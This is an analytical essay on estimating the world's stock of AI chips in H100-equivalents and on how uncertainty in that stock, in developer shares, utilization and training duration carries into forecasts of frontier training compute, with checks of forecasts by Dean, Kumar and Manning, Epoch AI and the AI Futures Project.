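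Forecasts leave the mix of chips uncertain. TrendForce cut Rubin's expected share of 2026 shipments from 29% to 22%, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales through July. To reach 22% for the year, Rubin would need to make up around 40% of shipments in the remaining months.

The choice of method matters less for the six weeks between October 25 and December 6. Nvidia's new guidance of $130 billion implies sales of about 2.4 million H100e in that time, or 2.6 million if Nvidia beats it by 7% again. Continuing the past year's revenue growth gives about 2.7 million. The methods differ more over the full quarter, where the revenue trend is about 16% above the guidance.

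## How errors carry into forecasts of training compute

Forecasters multiply the estimated chip stock by five more numbers to work out how large a model someone could train. The two numbers that describe who uses the chips and what they use them for are much less certain than the stock estimate.

### From the stock to one training run

Training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), is the product of all six:

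training compute = stock × developer's share × largest run's share × peak speed × utilization × duration

The table works through this with round numbers, starting from the stock at the end of 2025.

| Input | Illustrative value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 20 million H100e | 20 million H100e |
| One developer's share | 10% | 2 million H100e |
| Share of its chips in its largest run | 25% | 500,000 H100e |
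| Peak speed of an H100 | About 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second | 10²¹ operations per second |
| Utilization | 30% | 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Duration | 100 days (8.64 million seconds) | 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

These inputs are plausible, but they don't describe any particular model. The two shares multiply to 2.5% of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, gives the same figure for the share of installed capacity that a frontier training run uses while it operates.

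The peak speed in the table is for 8-bit arithmetic because H100e is an 8-bit unit. An H100 does only about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, so a developer who trains in 16-bit arithmetic would get 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP from the same chips in the same time. Developers use both formats. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift in training from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic between 2019 and 2025, and partly on to 8-bit. A forecaster who multiplies H100e by the 8-bit speed and compares the result with a 16-bit estimate will be off by a factor of two, apart from any other errors.

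The last two inputs, utilization and training duration, also vary. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) assumes 35% utilization in pre-training, when a model learns from a large body of data, and 20% in post-training, which refines it afterward. If developers move more of their compute into post-training, as Dean expects, average utilization will fall. Epoch AI cites reports that frontier training has settled at around two months, while the training periods in Dean's forecast last from about five months to a year.

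### How the errors combine

Suppose each input has a 90% range of a factor *f*, meaning that it runs from the central value divided by *f* to the central value times *f*. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the range of the product is a factor *F*, where

(ln *F*)² = the sum of (ln *f*)² over all inputs

The ranges below are also illustrative. The table omits peak speed because specification sheets give it, though the figure depends on whether the calculation uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

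| Input | Range (factor) | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 1.5 | 13% |
| Developer's share | 2 | 38% |
| Largest run's share | 2 | 38% |
| Utilization | 1.3 | 5% |
| Duration | 1.3 | 5% |

The result is uncertain by a factor of about 3.1 in either direction, which gives a range of 0.8 × 10²⁷ to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the worked example.

Knowing the stock exactly would lower the overall uncertainty only to a factor of about 2.9, whereas knowing the two shares exactly would lower it to 1.7, even with the stock still uncertain by a factor of 1.5. That range for the stock is generous for the end of 2025, since the known discrepancies in the count come to less than 10% of the world total. The range for duration is, if anything, too narrow. Widening it to a factor of two, which seems fair given how far Dean and Epoch differ, raises the overall uncertainty to a factor of about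 3.6.

For an estimate of a single run in the recent past, then, more work on counting chips would help very little.

### Growth over several years

A forecast also needs a growth rate. The table shows a stock of 20 million H100e growing 2.5 times a year, Epoch's newer rate, and 3.3 times a year, its older rate.

| Growth per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
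| 2.5 times | 50 million | 125 million | 312 million |
| 3.3 times | 66 million | 218 million | 719 million |
| Ratio | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

An error in the starting level stays the same size in percentage terms however far ahead the forecast runs, while an error in the growth rate compounds. If the true rate is 2.5x per year and a forecaster uses 3.3x, the growth error overtakes a level error of a factor of 1.5 after about 18 months. If the forecaster instead uses either end of a narrower range, 2.1x to 3.0x, that takes a little over two years. If the level is off by 10%, which is closer to what the evidence suggests, the growth error overtakes it within about six months.

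The shares still matter more than either. Adding the growth range of 2.1 to 3.0 to the earlier inputs raises the uncertainty about a training run three years ahead from a factor of 3.1 to about 3.5.

#### Converting an error into months

Many forecasts take the form of a date, such as when the first model will pass 10²⁸ FLOP. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year and its starting level is off by a factor *k*, the date on which it crosses any threshold moves by

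shift in years = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

| Error in level | Shift if growth is 2.5 times a year | Shift if growth is 4.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 month | 1 month |
| Factor of 1.5 | 5 months | 3 months |
| Factor of 2 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Factor of 3.1 | 15 months | 9 months |

The second column is for forecasts that assume training compute grows as fast as the stock. The third uses a growth rate typical of the largest training runs so far, which have grown faster than the stock because developers have used a rising share of the world's chips for them.

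When growth is fast, an error in the number of chips has little effect on the date when training compute is forecast to cross a given threshold. At the current growth rate, a 50% error moves that date by only five months. If growth fell to 1.5 times a year, the same error would move it by a full year, so forecasts that assume a slowdown need a more accurate count.

An error in the estimated growth rate shifts distant forecast dates more than near ones. If a stock of 20 million H100e grows 3.3 times a year instead of 2.5, it doubles two months sooner and reaches 300 million eight months sooner.

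### How much of the stock one developer has

Ownership is the easiest share to estimate, but it is the least useful for forecasting training compute. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from companies like these. Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, although Anthropic uses large numbers of both.

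Estimates of use are more relevant. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for five leading developers, in millions of H100e. The last column shows the 2025 figure divided by 16 million, roughly the number of H100e in operation at the end of that year if chips take a quarter to install.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Share of operating chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
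| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 4% |

The five developers together had about 38% of the chips in operation, up from roughly 29% a year earlier. Their combined computing power grew by a factor of 4.2 in 2025, while the world stock tripled. A forecaster who assumed their shares would stay at end-of-2024 levels would have underestimated their chips a year later by about a quarter, even with a perfect forecast of the world stock.

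The OpenAI figure is the most reliable of the large ones, because Epoch AI calculated it from the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed, which had reached 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Epoch AI checked it with a second estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. That estimate was 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million in the table, but 0.51 million for the end of 2024, a third more than the estimate from power capacity. Neither estimate includes the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise the totals by up to about 25%.

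The figures for DeepMind and Meta involve much more guesswork. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI had to estimate how much of each half supported DeepMind's models, and it put DeepMind's overall share of Google's chips at 32% to 67%. For Meta, Epoch had to estimate how many chips run the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and it put the share left for frontier AI at 33% to 80%.

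#### What goes into the largest run

The other share is harder to estimate, because developers rarely disclose how they divide their chips among training, experiments and inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final training runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute that year.

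The worked example fits within this limit, because 25% of a developer's chips for 100 days is only 7% of its chip time for the year. Reading "a quarter of the year's compute" as "a quarter of the chips for 100 days" would understate the total for final training by a factor of up to 3.7.

Meta's largest disclosed training run of 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, used 32,000 H100s. That is 13% of the 248,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Meta's frontier AI group had at the end of 2024, or 7% to 26% given the interval on that estimate.

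The highest published estimate of the share of compute used for all training, not just the largest run, is more than four times the lowest. Epoch AI reports that inference has received 60% to 80% of compute, which leaves at most 20% to 40% for training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) points out that another Epoch model put training at 90% in 2024. Different definitions may explain some of this gap, but a forecaster still has to choose a number.

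### Errors that are not independent

The factor of 3.1 is based on the assumption that the errors in the inputs are independent. In practice, several of them are related, which can make the combined error smaller or larger.

The estimate of OpenAI's compute is based on its power use, so revising the world stock would hardly change it. If the stock turned out to be 20% larger, OpenAI's share would be 17% smaller, and the product of the two would not change. It is therefore better to start the calculation from OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e than from the world stock. With the interval on that figure, and the other ranges as before, the uncertainty falls from a factor of 3.1 to about 2.3.

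Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's chips by taking Google's total from its own sales and ownership estimates, subtracting the chips not yet installed, and multiplying by DeepMind's share. If Epoch has undercounted TPUs by 10%, it has also undercounted DeepMind's.

Forecasters can also easily multiply a company's share by the wrong total. OpenAI's 11% is a share of the roughly 16 million H100e in operation. Multiplying it by the 20 million sold gives 2.2 million, which is 25% too high. If installation took two quarters, only about 12 million H100e would have been running, OpenAI's share would have been 14.5%, and the same mistake would overstate its chips by two-thirds.

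A developer's share of the stock and the fraction it puts into its largest run are probably linked as well, since a developer with fewer chips than its rivals has to put a larger fraction of them into one run to keep up. If the errors in these two estimates offset each other completely, the overall uncertainty would be a factor of 1.7, and if they always went in the same direction, it would be a factor of 4.4. The number of chips in a run and its duration can also offset each other, since half of a developer's chips running for 50 days do as much work as a quarter running for 100 days.

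Errors in the total and its growth rate tend to reinforce each other. For example, the apparent undercount of Blackwell chips in Epoch's January 2026 data lowers both. A forecast from those data would be about 5% too low at the start and more than 30% too low after three years.

### Four published forecasts

Dean's April 2025 forecast works step by step from a world total to individual training runs. Kumar and Manning's forecast, published the same month, predicts how many models will pass the compute thresholds in European and American rules. Epoch's *AI in 2030* mainly extends the trend in training runs. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, revised its forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

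| Forecast | Starting figure | Date | Growth per year | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | 10 million H100e | March 2025 | 2.25 times for the stock, 3.4 for the leading developer | Leader's share rises from 6% to 18%; 40% of its compute goes to training, falling to 20% |
| Kumar and Manning | 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | 2023 | 4.1 times | 40% to training, then 30%; 5–50% of that to the largest model |
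| Epoch AI | 3.7 million H100e, used only as a side check | Mid-2024 | 2.3 times for installed chips, 4–5 for training runs | About 2.5% of installed chips in one run |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | No world stock stated | Inputs last updated in December 2025 | None stated for the stock | None stated |

#### Checking Dean's stock

Epoch's January 2026 data include sales of about 0.28 million H100e in 2022, 1.3 million in 2023, 5.3 million in 2024 and 2.7 million in the first quarter of 2025, for a total of 9.6 million. The later correction to Amazon's Trainium2 count would lower this total by a few hundred thousand. Dean's starting point of 10 million was therefore within about 10% of Epoch's count, which is very good for a figure that predates Epoch's database.

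The match looks less impressive at other dates. The mid-2026 figure for Dean below interpolates between two year-end forecasts.

| Date | Dean's stock | Stock from Epoch's later data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million | +23% |
| March 2025 | 10 million | 9.6 million | +4% |
| End of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million | −10% |
| Mid-2026 | 27 million | About 32 million | −16% |

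Dean's line started too high and rose too slowly, and it happened to cross Epoch's around the date of publication. It started too high because Dean assumed that 2 million H100e of old chips existed before 2023, while Epoch's figures come to only about 0.6 million, even with Nvidia's older chips included. Dean's estimate of 5 million H100e produced in 2024 was slightly below Epoch's. Dean's definition leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance, such as the H20, which should make the total smaller, so it can't explain the excess.

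Dean derived the growth rate from the supply chain, expecting chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and packaging and memory to limit production growth to 1.65 times a year. The stock actually grew by about 2.6 times a year from March 2025 to mid-2026. By mid-2026 Dean's forecast was 16% too low, which put it only about two months behind.

Dean forecast 100 million H100e for the end of 2027. Extrapolating from 32 million in mid-2026 at 2.1 to 3.0 times a year gives 97 million to 166 million, so the forecast is now near the bottom of the reasonable range. Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) showed a much lower estimate of 64.8 million, which would mean growth of 1.6 times a year from mid-2026. Only three people had contributed forecasts, so its estimate deserves little weight. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects the world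 total to 2031, draws heavily on Dean's work and so doesn't independently confirm it.

#### Checking Dean's allocation

Dean's figures for the leading developer have held up fairly well. Dean put OpenAI at 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which is inside Epoch's later interval of 276,000 to 485,000. For a model in training from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean assumed that the leading company had 9% of 18 million H100e, or 1.6 million. Epoch's figure for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million.

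The next step, estimating the share of compute used for training, is weaker. Dean estimated that OpenAI used 40% of its 2024 compute for training runs and 4% for research experiments. Epoch later concluded that experiments took more of OpenAI's research and development compute that year than final training did. The two may define experiments and training runs differently, but by Epoch's account Dean's share for training is too high, perhaps by a lot.

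The compute in Dean's largest runs depends directly on the share of chips they use. The run from July 2025 to February 2026 used 40% of 1.6 million H100e. At 16-bit speed and 30% utilization, those chips would produce about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in eight months, which is Dean's figure. If only 15% of the chips had gone into the final run, the result would have been 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, an error far larger than any in the stock estimate.

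#### Why Kumar and Manning's runs are so much smaller

Kumar and Manning took part of their growth rate from Dean, yet the largest training runs they project are much smaller. Dean projects that a model will reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2027. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval includes no model above 10²⁸ FLOP before the end of 2027.

The difference comes mostly from their starting points. Kumar and Manning put the total training compute of notable models released in 2023 at 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The world had an average of roughly 1.2 million H100e that year. Running at 30% of their 16-bit speed, those chips could have done about 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations, so the known models account for a little over 1% of the total. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounts for under half a percent. Dean gives the leading company's run 3.6% of the world's chips in late 2025 and 5% in 2026.

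Kumar and Manning's growth rate of 4.1 times a year is a weighted average. They found that training compute grew 6.3 times a year from 2017 to 2023, and they gave three times as much weight to Dean's figure of 3.4. They applied Dean's figure to all AI workloads, but it describes only the leading company. It is the product of the stock's growth, 2.25 times a year, and the growth of that company's share of the stock, 1.5 times a year.

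This does little harm through 2027. Dean projects that the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier efforts at Google, Meta and in China will rise from 23% to 77% in three years, which is also about 1.5 times a year. The same growth would take the combined share past 100% in 2028, so Kumar and Manning need some other justification for that year, the last in their forecast. Their forecast still doesn't require more chips than exist, because it starts from such a small part of the world's capacity.

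Kumar and Manning tested their forecasting model on 2020 through 2023, and its intervals contained every count of AI models they checked. They had fitted it to data from 2017 to 2023, so this is weaker support than a test on new data would give. For the end of 2024, it predicted no AI models above 10²⁶ FLOP, because they had set that year's largest training run at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By April 2025 there were two public models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

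Kumar and Manning forecast 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP for the end of 2026, with an interval of 12 to 38. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 "by 2026", using a model of investment and the distribution of compute. This agrees with Kumar and Manning's figure of 7 for the end of 2025 if "by 2026" means the start of the year, but falls below their interval for the end of 2026 if it means the end of the year.

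They forecast that in each year from 2025 to 2028, 14 to 16 models will come within a factor of ten of the largest model to date. This count hardly depends on the level of compute. Doubling the world's chips would enlarge both the largest model and the models close to it in size, so the count would stay about the same. A change in how evenly developers share the chips could alter it.

#### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

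Epoch's *AI in 2030* shows how quickly an error in the growth rate can exceed an error in the starting level. The report puts the stock available by mid-2024 at 3.7 million H100e, a figure it uses to check an estimate of electricity use. The January 2026 rows give 3.6 million for the same date. Extending 3.7 million at the report's growth rate of 2.3 times a year gives 19.6 million by mid-2026, compared with about 32 million in the later data. A forecast that started within about 2% of the later count would therefore have been almost 40% too low after two years.

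The AI Futures Project has moved away from basing its forecasts on the stock of AI chips. Its 2026 update forecasts when AI will be able to replace a company's human programmers, based on revenue, how much AI speeds up coding and the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The model still includes training compute, combined with improvements in software, but one of the forecasters noted that the input data hadn't changed since December and that investment now looked stronger than it had then.

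The group also graded AI 2027 but left out the scenario's compute predictions for late 2025 because it considered them out of date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put actual progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, even though the world's stock of chips was running ahead of Dean's forecast. A better count of chips would have moved the scenario's dates earlier, which would have made its overestimate of the pace worse.

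### Extrapolating training runs directly

A forecaster can extend the trend in the largest training runs without estimating the chip stock. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010 and projects runs of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Someone who extended the trend in 2020 would have predicted the largest run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. The method also needs no estimate of anyone's share, which removes the two most uncertain inputs in the chain.

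The method's weakness is that it doesn't limit a training run to the chips that exist. Training runs have been growing faster than the stock. If runs grow by a factor of 4.5 a year and the stock by 2.5, the largest run's share of the stock grows by a factor of 1.8 a year, assuming constant duration and utilization. Starting from 2.5% at the end of 2025, the largest run would need 10% of the world's chips by early 2028 and all of them by early 2032.

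Developers would be limited by the chip supply well before that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. Epoch has since measured slower world growth, of 2.5 times a year. At that rate, their share would double in about one and a half years and reach 80% in about three. After that, the two companies' compute could grow no faster than the chip supply.

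According to Epoch AI, developers increased training compute mostly by using more chips, but also by training for longer, and training times may now have stopped rising. The performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5 times a year, more slowly than the compute used in training runs. Pilz and colleagues extend that trend to a system of 2 × 10²² 16-bit operations per second in June 2030, equivalent to about 20 million H100s. At 30% utilization, such a system would take over six months to reach 10²⁹ FLOP. A developer who wanted to finish in two months would have to spread the run over several sites.

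Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect slower growth. Larger projects take longer to get from planning to a finished product, and investors unsure of their returns will prefer to expand in steps and see how each one pays off.

Whether the trend fits the supply of chips by 2030 depends heavily on which run it starts from. At 16-bit speed and 30% utilization, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days needs about 39 million H100e. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year from the end of 2025, it will be about 780 million H100e at the start of 2030, so the run would use 5% of it. But if runs started at 2.5% of the stock in 2025 and their compute grew 4.5 times a year, they would need 26% of the stock by then and reach about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The results differ because Epoch describes 10²⁹ FLOP as a thousand times the largest models of 2025, which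 implies about 10²⁶ FLOP for those models, while 2.5% of the world's chips in the worked example produce 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 16 bits.

This suggests using the stock more modestly, to set an upper limit on the trend. If no developer has more than 20% of the world's chips or puts more than half of them into one run, the largest possible 100-day run at the start of 2030 is about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That limit allows Epoch's projection of 10²⁹ FLOP but rules out 5 × 10²⁹, even if the stock estimate is off by a factor of 1.5. The stock's growth rate matters more. If the stock grows by a factor of 2.1 a year, the limit falls to about 10²⁹ FLOP, which is only just enough for Epoch's projection.
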